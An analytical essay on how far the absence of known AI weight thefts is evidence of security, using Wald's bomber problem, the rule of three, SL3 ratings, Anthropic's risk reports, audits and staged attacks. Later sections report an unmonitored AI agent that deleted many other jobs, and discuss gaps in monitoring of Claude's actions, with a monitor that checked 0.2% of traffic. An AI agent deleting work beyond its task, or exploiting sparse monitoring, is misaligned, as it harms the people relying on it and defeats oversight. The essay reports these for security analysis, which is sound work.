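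The same absence of known theft can therefore be strong or weak evidence that none occurred. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people report having had no burglary with one where only 10% do. We can't be certain that either city is free of burglars, but we can be more confident about the first.

It also matters whether anyone asked. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023), 325 people read about a politician who ignored a question about whether a tax reform had made the country richer. They took the silence as a sign that it hadn't, and more strongly so if the politician was the finance minister, who would know, or was speaking in parliament, where lying was illegal. The reasoning seems sound, because a minister who could truthfully have claimed success would have done so.

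An AI company would presumably like to say that nobody has stolen its weights. If it says so freely but avoids the question where a false answer carries penalties, that is reason for suspicion. If it never comments on security at all, its silence is about equally likely whether or not a theft has occurred, so it should change nobody's mind. A company's refusal to answer a direct question is therefore mildly worrying, even though a lack of news reports can be mildly reassuring.

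### Wald's missing planes

The classic warning about missing cases comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, the American military wanted to add armour where returning bombers had the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places with few holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the story's dramatic details. Wald's surviving memoranda are highly technical and don't advise the military on what to do. But W. Allen Wallis, who worked with Wald, later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. He also confirmed the main point, that hits on vulnerable parts were less likely to show up on returning planes.

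The memoranda, reprinted as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, include an example with 400 planes. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, four with three, two with four and two with five. The other 20 don't return. Wald wanted to know how dangerous a hit was, but nobody could inspect the lost planes, which mattered most for the answer.

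Wald's trick was to imagine the enemy firing dummy bullets, so that every plane came home with all the hits in store for it. If a real plane survives each hit with probability *q*, the 32 planes that returned with one hit are a fraction *q* of those due one hit. The 20 with two hits are a fraction *q*² of those due two, and so on. Since 80 of the 400 planes were due at least one hit,

32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

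The solution is *q* ≈ 0.851, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing down a plane. This assumes that enemy fire caused all the losses and that earlier hits didn't weaken a plane.

The calculation works only because somebody counted the planes at take-off. Without that count of 400, the 380 returning planes would be equally consistent with no losses, if hits were harmless, and with 212 losses, if each hit had an even chance of downing a plane.

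Wald could calculate how many bombers were missing because he knew how many had taken off. Nobody has such a count for weight thefts, since a thief copies the weights and leaves the originals on the developer's servers. An analyst of the public record therefore has to assume how much is missing by choosing a value for *v*.

### Has a theft happened?

Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies have had their weights stolen. If *v* is 10%, the public knows of 30 of these thefts. Of the 970 companies with no known theft, 270, or 28%, have had their weights stolen. An analyst who put the chance of theft at 30% before considering the absence of a known theft should therefore lower it to 28%.

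With *p* for the probability before considering the silence,

probability of a theft, given silence = *p*(1 − *v*) ÷ (1 − *pv*)

| Probability before | *v* = 0.1 | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 29% |

The absence of a known theft multiplies the odds that one occurred by 1 − *v*, where *v* is the probability that a theft would have become public. At *v* = 0.1, this barely changes anyone's estimate, so a person who started at 5% and a person who started at 80% will still disagree. At *v* = 0.9, it should lower both estimates substantially.

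The starting probability must not already account for the absence of known theft. Someone who says "about 5%, because we would have heard" has already counted that absence, and putting the 5% into the formula counts it again. A better starting point would be the probability that person would have given, based on the thieves' motives and skills and the company's defences, before learning whether any theft had come to light.

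The formula also treats all thefts as equally visible. Suppose the 30% consists of a 15% chance of theft by a clumsy thief, with a *v* of 0.9, and a 15% chance of theft by a patient one, with a *v* of 0.05. If no theft becomes known, the chance that a clumsy theft happened falls to about 2%, while the chance that a patient one did rises to about 17%. The total has fallen from 30% to 18%, but nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the patient thief. This is Wald's problem again, and it means that the absence of known theft is least reassuring about the attackers who worry governments most.

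If a company may have suffered several thefts, *v* should be the chance that at least one of them is public. For two independent thefts, each with a 10% chance of being public, that is 19%.

### How frequent could thefts be?

Surgeons face a similar problem when a new operation has not yet gone badly wrong. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a rule of thumb to them, the rule of three. If none of *n* patients suffered a complication, we can be 95% confident that its risk is at most about 3/*n*. The rule comes from asking how high the risk could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no complication:

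(1 − risk)^*n* = 0.05, which gives risk ≈ 3/*n*

Eypasch applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or even 12%.

A surgeon can hardly overlook a death on the operating table, so *v* was close to 1 for those patients, but some side effects are easier to miss. When a treatment is reported to have had no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

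For weights, the natural unit is the lab-year, meaning one company exposed for one year. Five companies over four years make 20 lab-years. If thefts happen at a steady rate and a fraction *v* of them become public, the upper bound is

thefts per lab-year ≤ 3 ÷ (*nv*)

| *v* | Equivalent lab-years with full visibility | Upper bound per lab-year | Upper bound over all 20 lab-years |
|---|---|---|---|
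| 1 | 20 | 0.15 | 3 thefts |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.3 | 6 thefts |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.5 | 30 thefts |

At a visibility of 10%, 20 quiet lab-years are worth only two, and they can't rule out 30 thefts.

That does not mean 30 thefts are likely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns against treating the upper bound as an estimate. It discusses a new dye for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old dye. But doctors already know something about such dyes. When Winkler and colleagues started from the old dye's risk, the upper bound fell to 0.11%, and the best estimate was 0.022%.

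An analyst can include prior knowledge about weight theft in a similar way, by counting it as extra quiet lab-years. If other evidence that thefts are rare is worth ten fully visible lab-years, the bound at *v* = 0.1 drops from 1.5 to 3 ÷ (10 + 2), or 0.25. The improvement comes almost entirely from the prior knowledge, because ten of the twelve lab-years are the analyst's opinion rather than part of the record.

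More years without a known theft won't fully solve this, because the record can only limit the product of the theft rate and the share of thefts that become public. A rate of 0.02 thefts per lab-year, all of them made public, gives the same expected number of public cases as a rate of 0.2 with 10% made public. Winkler and colleagues note that prior information is especially important when data can't separate two unknowns.

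They also show how a cautious figure can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three as a "conservative" estimate of the false alarm rate put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8%. Using all the available information put it at 5.3%. Similarly, an official who assumed 1.5 weight thefts per lab-year to be safe might conclude that foreign states already have everything, so there is little point in paying for better security.

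The calculation rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that thefts are independent. One operation can reach many organisations at once, as in the SolarWinds hack. If every theft operation hit all five companies together, the 20 lab-years would amount to only four independent observations, and the bound with perfect visibility would rise from 0.15 to 0.75.

The second assumption is that the rate is constant. States may have cared less about AI in 2023, so the absence of known thefts that year is weak evidence about the rate in 2026. Visibility isn't constant either, because recent thefts have had less time to become public. If *v* is 20% for thefts in the earliest of the four years and falls to 15%, 10% and 5% in the later ones, the 20 lab-years are equivalent to 2.5 with full visibility, and the bound is 1.2, compared with 0.75 if *v* is 20% throughout.

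### Is the company secure?

The expected number of thefts is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Risk analysts routinely treat these two factors separately. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025), for example, splits the frequency of losses into how often attackers act and how susceptible the target is. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* makes a similar split for AI-related attacks and sorts the attackers by RAND's five classes.

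The public record combines how often attackers try to steal weights with the share of attempts that succeed. A company that faces ten attempts a year and stops 98% of them can expect 0.2 thefts a year, the same as a company that faces one attempt every five years on average and stops none. If attempts arrive at random, each company has about an 82% chance of getting through a year without a theft. Their records will look alike even if every theft becomes public. Only information about the attempts can show which company has the better defences.

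The absence of known theft can distinguish companies with different expected numbers of thefts, but only slowly. For example, a company with strong security might expect 0.05 thefts a year and one with weak security might expect 1. For each, the chance of a year with no public theft is e^(−expected thefts × *v*), where *v* is the chance that a theft becomes public and e is about 2.718.

| | *v* = 0.1 | *v* = 0.9 |
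|---|---|---|
| Chance of a silent year, strong company | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| Chance of a silent year, weak company | 90.5% | 40.7% |
| Ratio | 1.1 to 1 | 2.35 to 1 |
| Probability that a company is the strong one, starting from 50% | 52% | 70% |
| Silent years needed for a ratio of 20 to 1 | 32 | 3.5 |

A year without a known theft is nearly useless as evidence when visibility is low and only moderately informative when it is high. At *v* = 0.1, an analyst can't wait the 32 years needed for an answer, because nobody will keep the same models, staff and defences that long.

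Even this comparison assumes that the weak company's extra thefts come from worse security. They might come from extra attention instead.

Researchers have run into this problem with real data. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of attempts to measure cyber risk, shows how simple comparisons can link more security spending to more break-ins. Once studies account for each organisation's threats and exposure, indicators of security matter a good deal.

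### Choosing a range for visibility

Visibility (*v*) has the most influence on how much can be inferred from the absence of known theft, but how precisely an analyst needs to know it depends on the question. If *v* is between 5% and 30%, a 30% starting probability of theft falls to between 29% and 23%, which is close enough for most purposes. Over the same range of *v*, the upper bound on the theft rate for 20 lab-years falls from 3 to 0.5 thefts per lab-year. When *v* is low, the updated probability of theft depends mostly on the starting probability. For questions about a company's security, the number of attempts matters most.

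A range for *v* should refer to a particular kind of thief, a particular age of theft and a particular standard of proof. "A patient state, in the past two years, confirmed by the company or a government" is specific enough. The analyst can then give a low and a high figure for each of the four steps by which a theft becomes public:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detects an intrusion | 20% | 50% |
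| Investigators recognise that weights were copied | 50% | 80% |
| Someone discloses it | 30% | 60% |
| Outsiders believe it | 70% | 90% |
| All four | 2% | 22% |

These figures are invented, like the others. Multiplying all the low figures together, and then all the high ones, makes the range rather wide, since the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A wide range is reasonable because *v* is unknown. With this range, a 30% starting probability falls to between 25% and just under 30%.

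Readers can also check a proposed value of *v* by working backwards to the average it requires for each step. A value of 50% requires an average of about 84%, and 90% requires about 97%. Anyone who finds 97% absurd for detecting a patient intelligence service therefore has reason to reject 90% for *v*.

### Common mistakes

The most common error is to treat *v* as 1, usually without noticing. "There are no confirmed cases" becomes "it has never happened", which would follow only if every theft were publicly confirmed. *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies* avoids a similar error. It notes that when a study doesn't mention a side effect, it is often unclear whether the side effect didn't occur or just wasn't reported. The paper therefore includes only studies that reported on the side effect being analyzed. An analyst could likewise count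 only the lab-years for which a company has said whether anyone took its weights. This would leave far fewer than 20 lab-years, and the statements would still cover only the thefts that the company knew about.

The absence of known theft is evidence against theft unless *v* is zero, and even a low *v* casts doubt on extreme claims. If states had carried out 100 separate thefts of frontier weights, and each had an independent 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be about one in 38,000. Someone who believes this happened would have to argue that the thefts all depended on a few shared operations or that *v* is far below 10%. The absence of known theft is also good evidence against thefts by people who have to make themselves known. A criminal gang that steals weights for ransom must contact the company, and may publish the files if the company doesn't pay. With a *v*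 of 0.8, a 30% probability of such a theft falls to 8%.

Past safety is also an unreliable forecast if attackers' abilities and the value of the weights are rising, because even a correct estimate of the past theft rate goes out of date. Suppose a company could expect 0.05 thefts in its most recent year, and that each year afterwards the number of attempts doubles and each attempt becomes 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The expected number of thefts triples every year, to 0.15 and then 0.45, and the chance of at least one theft in a year rises from about 5% to 36% within two years. Better defences could cancel out the increase, but the company's lack of known thefts is no evidence that they will.

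## Checking the record against audits, company reports and known intrusions

Analysts have better evidence of how well a company protects its weights than years without a known theft. Outsiders have rated Anthropic and OpenAI on RAND's scale, Anthropic has publicly described its defences, and intruders have got into other parts of AI companies' systems, apparently without reaching the weights. The value of this evidence depends on who produced it and how much they could see.

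### The SL3 ratings

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal gangs and industrial spies but not state-backed hackers. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters summary in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

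Other outlets repeated the story within a day, but they all relied on the Financial Times, so their reports add no evidence. Some of the wording also became less precise. Reuters wrote "at or just below" level three, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, wrote "at or below", which would also describe a company at level one.

Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has studied how both companies protect themselves, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Her remark counts for more than an anonymous one because a named expert has a reputation to lose. But she could be one of the two unnamed people, so an analyst should not count three witnesses. Anne Neuberger, a former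 deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about AI's risks and what they spend on security. Her judgement concerns their effort and doesn't place either company on the scale.

According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This objection is serious because RAND's benchmark for SL3, for instance, includes two independent layers of security, and nobody can count layers from outside. A rating made this way can be too low if the assessors don't know about a control, or too high if a control that looks good in a public document has exceptions or doesn't work. The objection is therefore a reason to have less confidence in the rating, but not to raise it.

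The objection matters most for judging whether Anthropic has reached SL3 or just missed it, and much less for judging whether Anthropic could stop a leading state, because Anthropic itself says it can't promise that.

Even a flawed rating can be stronger evidence about a company's security than many years without a known theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assessors without access would rate a company below SL4 90% of the time if it was below SL4 and 20% of the time if it wasn't. A rating below SL4 would then multiply the odds that the company is below SL4 by 4.5. In the earlier comparison of a strong company with a weak one, a year without a known theft shifted the odds by a factor of 1.1 when *v* was 10%. It would take about 16 such years to shift the odds by a factor of 4.5.

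Two independent assessments of this quality would shift the odds by a factor of about 20. But assessors who couldn't see Anthropic's systems probably relied partly on what Anthropic had published. If so, the rating and Anthropic's own account are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### What Anthropic says it can stop

Anthropic grades its protections on its own scale, AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-3 sounds like RAND's SL3 but commits Anthropic to something different. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, divides attackers as follows.

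| In scope for ASL-3 | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Cybercriminal groups | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Politically motivated hackers | Around ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, able to build new attacks on flaws that software makers don't yet know about |
| Corporate spies | "Sophisticated" insiders |
| Unsophisticated insiders | |

Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it refers to access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with the right permissions is therefore out of scope, as is anyone at Anthropic in the position of the employee who leaked Miqu.

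The assessors may have put Anthropic just below SL3 because of insider threats. RAND's SL3 should stop disgruntled employees as well as criminal gangs, so a company could do everything that ASL-3 promises and still miss SL3 because it isn't protected well enough against its own staff. This is only a guess about the assessors' reasoning, but Anthropic could meet ASL-3 without being fully at SL3.

The exclusion was narrower until 14 May 2025, explicitly covering only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, in the same month that it first released a model under ASL-3. Anyone comparing the company's security over time should therefore compare the scopes, because the standard kept the same label after it was changed to cover fewer insiders.

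The exclusion of states is also not entirely clear, because it can be hard to say when an operation begins to "specifically target" one of its victims. The SolarWinds hackers, for example, planted their back door widely and only then chose which victims to pursue.

Anthropic kept this scope in its August report and added that no frontier developer meets the higher bar, according to rud.is. Anthropic's admission about itself is credible, since a company gains little from advertising a weakness to foreign spies. It does gain something, because it avoids making a promise it might break, and admitting that states could get in supports a request for government help. Anthropic's claim about its rivals is weaker evidence, because it makes the company's own gap look normal and Anthropic presumably has no more access to OpenAI's systems than RAND had to Anthropic's.

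### Ten controls, six hidden caveats

Both reports list the same ten security controls. Grouped by purpose, they are:

| Purpose | Controls |
|---|---|
| Stop malicious software and fake logins | Only pre-approved programs run on employees' devices; staff log in with hardware keys |
| Limit who can reach the weights | A second employee approves access; only approved company devices can log in; privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour; systems reject sensitive requests from unapproved network locations |
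| Contain an intruder and hinder copying | Separate networks for different levels of sensitivity; limits on transfer speed; a block on writing weights to outside storage |
| Notice an attack | Central logging with automatic detection of anomalies |

These measures are sensible, but the list doesn't show how well they work. Anthropic has not published how many people can request access to the weights, how many exceptions each rule has, or how often staged thefts have set off alarms.

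The February report has much better evidence on a related subject, Anthropic's monitoring of Claude for harmful actions when employees use it for programming. In an early test on 187 invented attack scenarios, the AI model that does this monitoring caught 91%. The appendix on weight security mentions an alarm but doesn't report how often it detects attacks.

A detection rate would also be incomplete without the share of activity that is checked. In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of its monitors examined only 0.2% of one kind of internal traffic. According to rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened on that kind of traffic. A monitor that recognised 91% of the harmful exchanges it examined, but examined only 0.2% of them, would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of catching an isolated one. These monitors are designed to detect misbehaving AI,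 not theft. The logging that protects the weights may cover far more activity, but outsiders can't tell how much from the words "central logging".

The redactions make the list even harder to judge. In February, Anthropic marked a redaction on one of the ten controls, approval by a second employee, and blacked out the entire appendix that precedes the one on weight security. By August it had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so readers can't tell whether a given control has a hidden caveat.

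Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the February redactions, which is reasonable because a published list of gaps would help attackers. The increase from one to six doesn't prove that security got worse, since Anthropic may have written down more of the exceptions. But readers can't tell whether a redacted caveat covers one old server or half the company.

Another sign to look for is disruption to a company's work. Rosen told the Financial Times that reaching a higher level would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and letting fewer employees near sensitive information. Mehta adds that such measures could slow the development of models. An auditor would have good reason to question a company's claim that it had reached SL4 if its researchers worked exactly as before.

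### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

Anthropic serves its models partly through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff may have physical access to the machines. Whether a theft by one of these people would break the ASL-3 standard depends partly on how Anthropic classifies them. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic has promised strong protection against ordinary outsiders and suppliers.

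Critics have argued in an online discussion that data-centre technicians and cloud executives can't be insiders. Anthropic's policy dealt with suppliers and its own workforce under separate headings, and its insider-risk programme covered only the workforce. On that reading, the technicians and executives are suppliers, so Anthropic has to be able to stop them.

The person replying from Anthropic's side accepted a good part of this. They counted partner employees among the attackers in scope if those employees had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. Their impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but they said the judgement was not theirs to make and that they didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. They also pointed out that Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone out of scope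 as a security incident.

That leaves a narrower disagreement, because the written definition and the informal reply may classify the same technician differently. The February definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access to systems that process weights, and a technician who maintains those systems arguably has it. The reply is also an impression from someone who said they did not know the details, so it is much better evidence of what Anthropic intends than of how secure the partners are.

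The classification doesn't change what a technician can copy, so an analyst assessing whether the weights are safe should ask how many people at each partner, in any category, could access them. That number may well be rising. According to rud.is, Anthropic warned in August that its attack surface grows as new computing capacity comes online at providers with uneven security.

### Other developers

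Much less is public about the other developers. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but these are targets and do not show what level the company has reached. xAI's framework from the same year claimed enough security to stop a motivated non-state attacker. That claim covers roughly the same attackers as Anthropic's and does not extend to states.

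OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). This suggests that OpenAI takes foreign espionage seriously, but it is a poor measure of protection, because a company might hire intelligence officers after years of good security or after a security scare.

Ranking the companies by the failures they have admitted would be a mistake, because the selection effect also applies here and the developer that looks hardest and publishes most will seem to have the most problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The August report left thezvi moderately more positive about Anthropic, because thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them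 all. That conclusion depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst mistakes.

### What "no weights accessed" rests on

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They had used it on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. This seems to be the episode that journalists had attributed to a Discord group. The route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview could be accessed for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

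Anthropic says that nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. Even someone who distrusts the company's logs can believe the statement about weights, because an API key lets its holder collect answers but not download the model. The contractors also came in through a vendor's environment rather than Anthropic's main service. If they had taken over the account of an engineer who works with the weights, Anthropic would need far stronger evidence for the same statement.

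Companies use similar wording for different findings. "The intruder reached a system with no path to the weights" depends on how the company built its network, which an auditor could check long afterwards. "Our logs show no access to the weights" depends on the logs being complete for the whole period. "We have no evidence that anyone accessed the weights" may mean only that nobody has found any. In April, Anthropic used wording close to the third statement about its own systems, and by August it said flatly that nobody had taken weights. It may have finished its investigation in between, but the stronger wording is the only evidence readers have of that.

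In the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messages, the claim that the hacker never reached the models has weaker support because it came from two anonymous sources. They may well be right, but an outsider cannot check whether they knew this from the network's design, from the logs, or from what executives had told them.

Two other disclosures from August show why complete logs matter. In one, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs. The company can't confirm this because it wasn't monitoring the agents and has no record to check.

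In the other case, a software setting turned off the filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons on the platforms Anthropic's contractors use. It also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic could review the conversations afterwards only because it had kept the transcripts, and it found no clearly concerning misuse.

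Neither case involved a theft of weights, but both show that something can go wrong without the company having a record of it. Anthropic drew a similar lesson about the filters, writing that it now saw an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

They also show that a company report, even an honest one, can only cover the places where the company thought to look. Anthropic published its February report while the filters were still off, and the report did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

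Anthropic did not discover any of these incidents through an alarm in its own systems. It learned of the contractors from a tip, and of the unmonitored agents because jobs disappeared. It began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. These incidents are not a fair sample, because those that an alarm stops early are less likely to become large enough to report. Still, they are a reason to keep the detection step in *v* well below 100%, even for a company that reacts within 90 minutes.

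### What an independent auditor could add

An auditor with access could settle many questions that outsiders have to guess at. The auditor could read the six hidden caveats, count the people who can copy the weights, and compare the written rules with the actual settings. They could also check how far back the logs go and whether they cover the partners' machines.

The checks on Anthropic that have become public each lack something.

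| Check | Independent? | Access | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's assessment | Yes | None to internal systems, by Anthropic's account | Weight security |
| Anthropic's risk reports | No | Full | Weight security, among other risks |
| Review of the August report by Mythos 5 | No | Internal messages, documents and code | Whether the report was faithful to what Anthropic knew |
| Three-week test by an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | Yes | The monitoring system | Monitoring of Anthropic's own AI agents |

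None of the four combines independence, inside access and a focus on the weights. The third is the oddest, because Anthropic had one of its own models check the draft for 24 minutes, with extensive internal access. Its review included the criticism that the draft fully redacted an incident Anthropic could have described in general terms. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this criticism, but its own model is not an independent reviewer.

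Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers how to select external reviewers and what access to give them. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep it to its public mission, can request an external review of the risk reports. The Trust had not requested one for the August report, as The Next Web and thezvi noted.

On the day of the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to get access to AI developers' internal systems. Anthropic could address its own objection to the SL3 rating by giving that kind of access to RAND or another qualified evaluator.

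Audits have limits too. The company usually decides which systems the auditor examines and often pays for the audit. A list of required measures is also easier to audit than a general aim, and Anthropic has moved away from lists. Earlier versions of its policy gave specific controls for ASL-2 and ASL-3, which the company came to find "overly rigid". An auditor now has to judge whether the protections are good enough against most attackers, and competent auditors may disagree.

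Knowing what the attacker can do is harder. Private auditors know how criminals break in, because victims hire firms to investigate, but the capabilities of the best intelligence services are largely secret. Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the companies. Auditors would need the same help for an SL4 rating to mean much.

### What a staged attack could add

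The public record doesn't show how many times people have tried to steal weights. A company can get a count of attempts under test conditions by paying a team to attack its systems. The team knows how often it tried, how often it succeeded and when it got in, so its results are evidence of both how strong the defences are and how likely the company is to notice a theft.

Suppose a team makes 30 realistic, independent attempts to reach the weights and fails every time. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed at most about 10% of the time. At a 10% success rate, ten real attempts would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one theft. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, the team would need about 300 failures in a row, and the chance of at least one theft in ten real attempts could still be almost 10%.

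Detection is just as hard to measure with a few trials, though even ten give a better estimate than a guess. If the company notices six of ten staged thefts, the best estimate of its detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

Real tests also find weaknesses. The METR employee discovered several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks, and by August Anthropic had fixed some of them. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, September 2026) describes a break-in that was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws with permission. A successful test of this kind proves that a weakness existed, but not that it led anywhere near the weights.

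An unsuccessful test proves less, because the testers are weaker than the attackers who matter most. Ten professionals working for three months would roughly match RAND's OC3, while an OC4 operation can have ten times as many people and the powers of a state. Authorised testers also can't threaten an engineer's family or spend years placing a spy on the staff, though RAND's list of attacks includes extortion and planted job candidates. A clean result from such a team would support a claim to SL3 but leave SL4 almost untested.

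The independence assumption is also doubtful. A team that makes 30 attempts tends to try similar ideas, and employees who know a test is happening may be unusually alert. The result also goes out of date when the company moves its weights to a new cluster or adds another cloud provider.

A company could publish the most useful test results without describing the flaws or helping a thief. Outsiders need to know how many attacks the team attempted, what class of attacker it imitated, how many attempts succeeded, how many the company noticed and how long that took. They also need to know the date of the test and whether it covered every place that holds a copy of the weights, including partners' data centres.
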